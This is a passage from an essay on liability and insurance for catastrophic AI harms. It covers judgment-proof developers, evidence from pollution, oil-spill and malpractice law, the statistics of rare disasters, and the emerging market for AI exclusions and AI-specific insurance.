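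The share of a larger harm that a developer would take into account depends on which measure of A is right. The table compares the $3 billion developer with a company like Anthropic, measuring the latter's A both as roughly the cash it could hand over and as everything its owners could lose.

| Harm | Developer with $3 billion | Large developer, counting $200 billion in cash | Large developer, counting its $1.5 trillion value |
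|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | 0.03% | 2% | 15% |

The market value is probably the better guide to incentives. Trout criticizes the simple model for ignoring future profits and everything else that people lose when their company fails. On that view, a large developer's incentive to prevent a disaster grows with the amount of harm up to about $1.5 trillion, then stops growing. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by one in a thousand. The delay would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to the developer's owners, so they would refuse it if it cost them $5 billion in profits.

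Large developers' wealth also makes Weil's punitive damages for near misses more practical. If a developer can pay $100 billion from its own funds, instead of the $10 billion Weil thought insurance would cover, the scheme needs only a tenth as many near misses per catastrophe, though it would still need 800,000 near misses for extinction.

None of this wealth is secure. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments could see its value collapse if sales slowed. If its shares fell to a total of $20 billion, its owners could lose no more than that, so liability would deter them less just when a hasty release that might save the company became much more attractive.

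Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share matters more. If he is right, developers' growing wealth has made victims of medium-sized disasters more likely to be compensated but has not made the disasters much less likely.

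### Small developers and people who modify open models

Shavell's result applies fully to small companies. Investors valued Imbue, one of the start-ups Trout lists, at about $1 billion in mid-2025. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $10 million to a company of that size, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Strict liability can even give such companies a competitive advantage. In the earlier example, a large developer would spend $150 million a year on the precaution and expected damages. A $3 billion developer selling an equally dangerous model would skip the precaution and expect to pay $60 million. The smaller developer could use the $90 million difference to lower its prices and attract customers, even though it has less reason to be careful.

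Someone who modifies an open-weight model at home may have little to lose from liability. Suppose a programmer with $50,000 in savings removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. Suppose also that this has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and that the disaster would have a 10% chance of being traced to the programmer. Since the programmer could pay at most $50,000, the expected payment is $100, which is less than the value of the time it would take to work on safeguards for one evening.

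An injurer may avoid paying for harm because they are not caught or because they don't have the money. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize earlier writers for treating these two problems as one. Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught, as in Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punitive damages, but only if the injurer can pay them. Multiplying a $10 billion judgment by ten has no effect on someone with $50,000. Prison might deter such a person, though it too requires finding the culprit. Shavell mentions it as a remedy for people with too few assets for the threat of damages to make them careful.

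Shavell also considers requiring anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to own a minimum amount of assets. He objects that this would exclude people who could pay for the harm they should expect to cause, but not for the worst harm they might cause. For example, a $10 billion minimum would exclude a $3 billion start-up that took the precaution and could afford its expected harm of $100 million a year. Shavell (2005) repeats the warning about excluding people with few assets in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The rule also wouldn't stop an anonymous programmer, who can download a model without anyone's permission.

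The remaining possibility is to make a richer party pay. For a modified model, that means the developer that released the weights. Shavell thinks extending liability this way reduces risk to the extent that the richer party can control what the injurer does. A developer loses that control once it publishes the weights, so its only real chance to prevent the harm is before release, when it decides whether to publish and what to remove from the model first.

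## Does the threat of liability prevent rare disasters? Evidence from other industries

No AI developer has yet had to pay for a disaster, so nobody can check directly whether developers take more care when they have more to lose. Economists have looked for this effect in other dangerous industries, mostly by comparing places where the law changed with places where it didn't.

### When companies have less to lose

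The clearest test comes from *Bestfoods*, the 1998 ruling that a parent company isn't liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleanup costs an average of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list, and the government has claimed billions from some companies. Before the ruling, appeals courts in seven of eleven regions were fairly willing to make a parent pay when its subsidiary couldn't. Courts in the other four refused unless the parent had abused the corporate form. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection in seven regions and changed little in the rest.

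Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using yearly emissions reports from plants owned by 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution. Production and employment hardly changed, so the plants apparently polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase. The changes came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, as Shavell's theory predicts.

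The 5–9% estimate is less reliable than it looks. About 85% of the reports show no ground pollution, while a few show enormous amounts, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure and took the logarithm. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that this common technique can get even the direction of an effect wrong. They reran the simplest of the pollution calculations on the same data with a Poisson regression, which handles zeros better, and the estimated 5% rise became a 5% fall. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a 27% fall to a 25% rise, so with this method the data can't show whether pollution rose or fell.

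Cohn and colleagues didn't retest the result on equipment and processes. That result is now the better evidence that limited liability reduces care, because it is based only on whether a plant made a change and so avoids the problem with logarithms. But it still shows a modest change in routine behavior. Plants reported process changes for only about 5% of their chemicals in a typical year, and putting waste in a landfill is an ordinary business decision rather than an accident.

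A company can also protect its assets by handing dangerous work to a smaller one. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies discharged the chemical illegally into the James River. Regulators fined the small company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

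Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs that such arrangements were common by studying the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when the law on long-term hazards at work became stricter. Workers often fall ill many years after exposure to such a hazard, which gives a company time to move its assets out of reach. In a later book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins link the change in the law to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. They suggest that larger companies may have been spinning off their most hazardous work. But they counted new firms, not transfers of work or injuries, and small firms can enter an industry for other reasons. For example, greater liability might have raised prices and so attracted newcomers that intended to pay their debts.

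### Strict liability for chemical spills

Between 1987 and 1995, the number of American states that held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. The other states required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin used this variation to test whether strict liability makes companies more careful. They counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state and year, which averaged about 13, and got very different answers from different methods:

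| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Compare states, allowing for their industry and population | More than twice as many |
| Also allow for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Treat the law as a response to earlier spills | About half as many |

Strict liability is unlikely to have doubled the number of injuries. States that had suffered many spills were more likely to adopt it, so in a simple comparison the law can appear to have caused the problem that prompted it. With the last method, Alberini and Austin tried to correct for this. They first estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its past spills, industries, voters and other characteristics. They then compared injuries with that estimated likelihood instead of the actual law.

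This correction assumes that past spills affect today's injuries only through the law, which is doubtful. A state with badly run chemical plants would have had many injuries in the past and would probably go on having them. In a simpler check limited to states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 2% for each year the law had been in force. That decline could be due to the law or to gradual improvements in safety for other reasons. Since the federal Superfund law already imposed strict liability for the worst sites in every state, the study can at best measure what the state laws added.

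The study also found signs that dangerous work had moved to small companies. Under strict liability, injuries rose with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 employees but not with the number of larger plants, whereas under negligence they rose with the number of larger plants. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports, however, that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to the law, and that existing small firms may have specialized in riskier processes.

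### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Tanker accidents are closer to the AI disasters people worry about, because a few very large spills do much of the damage. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased shipowners' liability and made it unlimited for gross negligence. The Act also required emergency plans and, by 2015, double hulls, which can prevent a spill when a ship runs aground.

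Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, modeled the number of spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, the oil price and the spread of double hulls. They found about 63% fewer spills of more than 10,000 gallons from 1991 onward than they would otherwise have expected. There were five such spills in 2004, while a model based on the years before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 predicted 26. That prediction extrapolates 14 years ahead from only 15 yearly observations. Both men had worked for the Coast Guard, which wrote the detailed rules under the Act.

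The 63% can't be attributed to liability alone, because the calculation compares the years before 1991 with those after it and so includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found it difficult to attribute the improvement to any one measure. Besides liability, it lists tougher action by ports, stricter standards at the societies that certify ships, and better inspections by the companies that charter them. The Act also applied to the whole country at once, so there is no American comparison group. Worldwide, tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes have fallen by over 90% since the 1970s, according to ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*. More than half of the largest spills since 1970 happened in the 1970s, so much of the improvement came before the Act.

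Liability may still have contributed to the improvement in the early 1990s, because the Act phased in double hulls too slowly for them to explain it. Spills of more than a million gallons had happened about once a year between 1973 and 1990, but none happened from 1991 to 1995. At the old rate, the chance of five years without one would have been under 1%, so something had probably changed, though the National Research Council warned that one or two accidents could have greatly altered the figures.

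Other evidence makes a large effect from liability seem less likely. Maniloff (2018), in *An estimate of the producer cost of liability for oil spills*, found no sign that the Act's liability rule had cost oil and gas producers much of their expected profits. Precautions may have been cheap, or producers may not have expected to pay for many spills. But the year after the Act passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that tanker owners around the world were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability. Industry officials, who had an interest in criticizing the law, warned that some of these methods could make spills more likely.

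### Doctors, hospitals and makers of implants

Medicine offers far more data, because hospitals treat millions of patients and many states have capped the damages that injured patients can win. If liability makes doctors more careful, care should get worse after a cap. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that patient safety in hospitals generally declined in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that didn't. But five states is a small sample, and Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no evidence of worse care after caps. They did find signs of better care where the law began to hold doctors to a higher standard.

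Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the treatment of active-duty service members, who couldn't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, with that of their families, who could. Immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits therefore seems wasted, at least in that system.

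These studies may disagree partly because a cap on damages changes little for an individual doctor. An insurer normally pays them, and the doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on past mistakes. In Frakes and Jena's results, what the law expected doctors to do mattered more than how much a patient could win. If AI is similar, clear standards of care might improve safety more than larger awards would.

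Liability can also drive useful businesses out of a market. In the late 1980s, jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon began to break up inside patients. The implants' maker went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, even though each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Congress protected the suppliers in 1998.

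Patents are an imperfect measure of the loss because they don't show how many patients the missing implants would have helped or harmed. The episode still illustrates Ramakrishnan's concern that under strict liability for AI, a company that bears all the risk but receives little of the benefit will withdraw. A frontier developer that earns billions from its models is unlikely to do that, but a supplier of training data or a free hosting site for open models is in a position more like DuPont's.

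### Why 94,000 company-years would be needed

None of these studies shows whether liability prevents catastrophes, and a direct test is practically impossible. Suppose each company in a dangerous industry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, and full liability would halve it. Researchers observe one group of companies with full liability and another with none, each for *n* company-years. (Ten companies observed for five years make 50 company-years.) They should expect *n*/1,000 disasters without liability and *n*/2,000 with it, a difference of *n*/2,000.

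Luck also affects both counts. For rare and independent events, the variance of a count equals its expected value, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(n/1,000 + n/2,000), or √(3n/2,000). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations:

n/2,000 = 2.8 × √(3n/2,000)

The solution is n = 2.8² × 6,000, or about 47,000. The two groups together therefore need 94,000 company-years, in which researchers would expect about 47 disasters without liability and 24 with it. The requirement falls in proportion as the event becomes more common:

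| How often the event happens without liability | Company-years needed in total | Time needed with ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 company-years | 94,000 | 9,400 years |
| Once in 100 company-years | 9,400 | 940 years |
| Once in 10 company-years | 940 | 94 years |
| Once per company each year | 94 | 9 years |

Ten AI developers would provide only 200 company-years of data in two decades. Their chance of avoiding a disaster in that time would be 82% if liability does nothing and 90% if it halves the risk. A long period without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that liability works. Even with thousands of companies, Akey and Appel had the same problem when they extended their data to 2014 to see whether the *Bestfoods* ruling led more subsidiaries to close. Only about 0.2% of plants closed each year, and the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

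Researchers therefore measure something more common, such as emissions, small spills or injuries, and assume that whatever reduces it also reduces disasters. That assumption is sometimes wrong. Precautions against falls and crushed fingers, for example, do little to prevent an oil well blowout. When a blowout caused the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to explode in 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history, executives were on board partly to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to the crew.

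### Why managers may neglect a loss the company would pay

Even a company with enough money to pay for a disaster may be careless, because its managers don't bear the whole loss. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could release a model three months early. This would add $500 million to the company's value, but also add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would bankrupt it. On average, the owners would gain $500 million and lose $1 billion, so they should wait. But a manager who owns $30 million of the shares and gets a $2 million bonus for an early release would come out ahead, because the expected net loss on those shares is only $150,000.

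Short tenures make the problem worse, because an executive will probably leave before a rare disaster happens. A company could pay its executives in shares that they can't sell for ten years, which would make them care about what happens after they leave. But every manager would still be judgment-proof in a sense, because none could lose more than they owned.

Stock options can further strengthen the incentive to take risks. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises above that level, but it is worth nothing at expiry whether the share price is slightly below that level or has collapsed. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* came from companies whose executives' pay increased most with the volatility of the share price. They found a similar pattern among parent companies that were close to financial distress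 or already had cleanup costs, possibly because these companies needed the money for more urgent things. Both findings use the pollution measure that Cohn and colleagues criticized, so they are suggestive at best.

Founders who still run their companies have larger stakes and tend to stay longer, which should make these problems less severe at some AI developers. But these founders may also be unusually optimistic. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-funded start-ups. He also mentions availability bias, the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Managers would then underestimate the chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened, and might start to take it seriously only after the first one.

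Trout also lists the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Something similar could happen with dangerous models. Suppose a type of model is too risky to release, and each of five developers has a one-in-three chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to release one anyway. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 87%. Liability is a poor remedy because it influences developers only through their own estimates of the risk. Once one developer releases a model, competition also puts pressure on the others, who may lose customers if they wait.

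### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings on parent companies probably apply to AI better than the other findings do, because they depend more on corporate law than on features of the chemical industry. The Kepone case suggests that a technology company might also give its riskiest work to an outside contractor instead of a subsidiary, though there is less evidence that large companies often did this.

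Strict liability may have less effect on AI developers than on chemical companies because the chemical companies had a better idea of how to prevent accidents. A plant manager who wants fewer spills can replace a valve, change a reaction or keep better records. An AI developer equally worried about lawsuits may not know how to stop an agent from misusing its access, so it may have to delay the release, do more research or accept the risk. Delay could still be valuable, and is part of what Weil hopes strict liability would achieve.

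Chemical companies could also estimate what they would owe. By 1997, accounting rules required American companies to record probable cleanup costs whenever they could reasonably estimate them. Of more than 900 publicly traded parent companies that Akey and Appel examined, 48% disclosed a cleanup in progress and 30% had set aside an allowance for future environmental costs. Such a figure is hard for managers to ignore when they see it in the accounts every year. AI developers have no comparable figure for catastrophic harm, because courts haven't decided who would owe what and there is no agreement on the probabilities.

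Researchers may soon be able to test whether liability reduces smaller AI incidents. California's attorney general had counted 80 by November 2026, and the calculation above requires only about 47 in one group and 24 in the other. But several incidents can share one cause, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent accidents. Models also change so quickly that a difference between two years could be due to changes in the technology rather than liability.

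Reporting is a harder problem. If a developer becomes liable for every incident it reports, it may report fewer incidents even if just as many occur, and liability will appear to have worked. The American system for reporting toxic emissions reduces the temptation to underreport by penalizing companies for false reports but not for high emissions. A similar rule for AI incidents would give researchers better data, though companies would still have reason to hide incidents if victims could use the reports to sue them.

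## How much AI risk insurers will cover: exclusions, new policies and capacity

Insurance premiums are a yearly expense, so they could make managers consider a disaster that no developer has yet had to pay for. They would change managers' decisions only if insurers sold enough cover that the risk of disaster made up a large part of the premium. In 2026, the largest reported cover for an AI developer's emerging risks was about $300 million, and dozens of insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from their existing policies.

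### Why insurers fear AI losses

An insurer relies on its customers not all having losses at the same time. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full limit. It should expect ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely be far from that. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is under 0.2%.

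Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model and suffer a loss only when that model fails. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. These are correlated losses, and they make the same cover far more expensive. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If investors want 10% a year for putting that capital at risk, the premiums work out as follows:

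| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $190 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $90 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $9 million | $990 million |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $109,000 | $1.09 million |

Few companies would pay $1.09 million a year for $10 million of cover. Selling more policies wouldn't help either if they all depended on one model, because with 4,000 policies the worst case would grow to $40 billion in claims. The standard deviation would fall from 31% of expected claims to 16% only if the 4,000 policies were independent.

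Real portfolios probably lie between these extremes, which makes the danger harder to see. If each company had a 0.9% chance each year of a loss of its own, and there were a 0.1% chance of a failure that hit every company, the one-in-200 loss would be only about $180 million. There would be a 99% chance of no shared failure in ten years. An insurer could therefore set premiums that accurately reflected a decade of claims and still be bankrupted by a shared failure the next year.

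*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a single event could affect many insurance policies at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for about 80% of the market, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A court ruling that widened liability would raise the expected claims on thousands of policies. But many companies that build on these models keep a rival's model as a backup, and developers patch flaws quickly. So far, no flaw shared across the technology has caused a major loss. Even the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost insurers less than $2 billion by most estimates, though much of the damage was uninsured.

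Another problem with insuring the leading developers is that there are too few of them for losses to average out. Suppose an insurer sold $10 billion policies to five developers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a full loss. Its claims would average $500 million a year, but it would pay nothing in 95% of years and $10 billion in nearly all the others.

Insurers also know little about what they would be insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses nine criteria that the industry uses to judge whether it can insure a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI and found that it failed three outright. Allen's main discussion lists these as the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much less the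 insurer knows than its customer, but his summary lists the frequency of losses instead of the average. The average is hard to estimate because one kind of error, confidently producing false content, has led to both a C$812 loss for Air Canada and a $110 million claim by Wolf River Electric against Google. Participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market also said in a 2025 survey that they collected little data on customers' use of AI before selling them a policy.

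### From silence to exclusions

In 2023 most business policies didn't mention AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) defines "silent AI" as risks that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Silence can favor the customer, since a policy that covers bodily injury ordinarily pays whatever the cause. But the customer may not find out whether it is covered until it makes a claim. Allen reports that a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

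Some insurers began excluding AI claims early. Hamilton's exclusion bars claims "in any way involving" generative AI. It probably dates from about 2023, because it gives Bard as an example and Google renamed Bard in February 2024. In 2025 W.R. Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies covering directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions (faulty professional work), and fiduciary liability (mismanaged employee benefits). It removes cover for claims over any "actual or alleged" use, development or deployment of AI, so a claimant could put a company's cover in doubt just by alleging that AI was involved. Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions or decisions, which could include an ordinary spam filter. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that the definition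 covers tools companies have used for years.

Exclusions became much easier to adopt in January 2026, when three standard forms from Verisk became available. Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy wording for much of the American market. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes what each form removes:

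| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury means wrongs such as defamation. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm that a company's goods or finished work cause after the company hands them over. If a hardware store's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured him, CG 40 47 would remove the store's cover for the injury, but CG 40 48 would not. If the chatbot falsely told other shoppers that he was a thief, either form would remove the store's cover for that claim.

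All three forms are optional, so an insurer decides whether to add one and a customer can try to negotiate its removal. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model would probably meet this definition. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions aimed at agents, which could remove any doubt about whether agents can be excluded.

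CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 matter most for catastrophes because they remove cover for injury and property damage. These are the losses that negligence law most readily compensates, and they were among the few AI risks that general and product liability policies still covered. The Geneva Association published a table comparing 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance, and Allen counts 90 of its 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap because it includes combinations nobody expects to be covered, such as patent infringement under an employment policy.

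### How many insurers use the exclusions

According to Allen, more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by September 2026, mostly using Verisk's forms. State regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show that it has done so. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it.

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the AI exclusion forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A co-founder of the start-up Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the risks they exclude. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent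 on AI in September. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies as of March 2026. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated and point to this commercial interest. Trout's co-authors include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND and staff of several insurers, though they didn't all endorse every claim.

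Exclusions may also remove less cover than their wording suggests. American courts usually read them narrowly, and an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if its policy might cover any part of it. A judge may refuse to apply an exclusion that would leave a customer with almost no cover, which could help a company whose whole business is AI. Older policies can also still pay, because many general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year even if the victim sues much later. A 2024 policy without an AI exclusion could therefore pay in 2027 for an injury that happened in 2024. As of July 2026, no leading case had tested the new AI exclusions.

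A single accident can also cause losses that none of several policies covers, which Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls gap risk. If an AI agent leaked a hospital's records and gave its patients bad advice, the cyber insurer might pay for the leak but not the advice, and the professional liability insurer might use an AI exclusion to refuse to pay. In Fenwick's view, cyber policies are still the most dependable source of cover. Some cyber insurers have expressly confirmed that they cover attacks carried out with AI.

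### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, meaning insurance that expressly pays for losses caused by AI. What triggers payment varies a good deal:

| Seller | When it pays | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | A system performs worse than an agreed standard | Companies whose systems Munich Re can evaluate |
| Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's underwriters Chaucer and Axis Capital | A system underperforms, gives false output or breaks regulations | Businesses using AI |
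| AIUC | A covered loss involving an AI agent | Companies certified against AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo (since January 2026) | Someone makes a claim over an AI error, defamation, infringement, injury, property damage or leaked data | Businesses that use other companies' generative AI |
| AXA XL (an addition to its cyber policy, since October 2024) | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, or violations of the EU's AI Act | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

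Munich Re's trigger is the simplest to apply. Suppose Munich Re and a bank agreed that a tool for screening mortgage applications would be right 95% of the time. If accuracy fell to 90%, the bank could claim without proving that anyone was careless. Testudo's policy covers claims that customers or outsiders make while the policy is in force, so it is closer to ordinary liability insurance.

Other companies have entered the market since. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, Coalition sells it too, and the People's Insurance Company of China has tried a policy for infringement and reputational damage. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports that the insurance broker Aon found insurers are mostly changing policy wording and selling a few selective products, not creating a broad new class of cover.

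The new policies have low limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. That could cover losses from a chatbot's false statements or a deleted database, but $50 million is only 0.5% of the cost of a $10 billion accident. Insurers also exclude some losses that could hit many customers at once, such as those from large-scale outages at model providers. Trout and colleagues consider the low limits and these exclusions reasonable in a young market, but together they leave much of the catastrophic risk outside the new policies.

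None of the policies in the table seems designed to cover a frontier developer for a catastrophe. Testudo won't insure developers that sell AI systems, or companies that modify foundation models to build their own. AXA XL covers companies with their own models, but only for a short list of losses that doesn't include mass injury. Trout and colleagues think the largest risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI, will need new institutions, possibly including an insurer that the frontier developers own jointly.

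### What the leading developers have

OpenAI bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by Allen. That is far less than the $10 billion or $20 billion that Weil and Trout suggested insurers could provide for one company. It is also small compared with the developers' own money. Anthropic held $131 billion in October 2026, so a $300 million policy would add about 0.2% to what it could pay.

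A policy of this size gives a developer little financial reason to take precautions, even if its premium is perfectly accurate. The $50 million precaution in the earlier example cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. On $300 million of cover, that would lower the insurer's expected claims by $3 million a year, so the premium discount would pay for only a small part of the precaution. Insurers would have to provide about $5 billion of cover before lower expected claims alone justified the precaution. Trout and colleagues think business customers could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if insurers first share data on accidents and build better models of shared failures.

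Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic has presumably discussed cover with brokers and insurers.

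Insurers need expertise as well as capacity. An insurer with $20 billion to commit might still refuse to cover AI risk because it can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 2% one. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Allen cites, concluded in June 2026 that insurers can't properly evaluate the most capable models, partly because developers restrict access to them. Those restrictions may be sensible for security, but they leave an insurer dependent on the company it would be insuring for information about the models.

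Developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and other risks. If Anthropic put $5 billion into a captive and then caused a $5 billion accident, its shareholders would still lose the money unless the captive had bought reinsurance. The developer therefore still has a reason to be careful, but no outsider has to judge whether it is safe. A captive could still help victims if it kept the money where the developer's other creditors couldn't reach it.

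### How much insurers could pay

Insurers have a great deal of money but have promised most of it for other purposes. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus, meaning assets minus what they expect to owe, of roughly $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024. Reinsurers worldwide held about $700 billion of capital. These figures overlap because both include some American reinsurers.

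| Amount | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | $0.3 billion |
| Insured losses from the September 11 attacks | Over $40 billion |
| Insured losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 | $65 billion then, or about $100 billion in today's money |
| Global reinsurance capital, end of 2024 | $700 billion |
| Surplus of American property and casualty insurers, end of 2024 | $1.1 trillion |
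| A million deaths, at $1 million in damages each | $1 trillion |

The industry could therefore survive a $100 billion AI disaster, about the size of Katrina. But it would never commit all its capital to one risk, because the same money backs policies on homes, cars and factories. Insured losses from natural disasters alone exceeded $100 billion in each year from 2021 to 2024. If reinsurers set aside 5% of their capital for AI, they would have $35 billion. That is roughly consistent with the judgment of Trout and colleagues that disasters costing in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Even at $1 million each, a million deaths would cost $1 trillion, which is more than all the world's reinsurance capital.

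The money available after a disaster might fall short of these figures. Insurers invest their premiums in shares and bonds, and a serious AI accident could push down the price of both while claims were arriving. The insurers that survived might also stop selling AI cover. After September 11, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which $100 billion of direct damage leads to trillions in lost output, partly because insurers withdraw and businesses stop using AI.

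Catastrophe bonds could bring in some money from outside the insurance industry. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes using them for extreme AI risk. Because investors pay in advance, the money is available even if the disaster bankrupts the developer. But the whole catastrophe bond market was only about $50 billion in 2025, and it mostly covered natural disasters, for which investors have decades of data and detailed models. An AI bond would also need a trigger that nobody could dispute. An earthquake bond can use the quake's measured magnitude, but investigators might argue for years about whether a chatbot contributed to a pandemic.

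### Whether exclusions lead to a priced market

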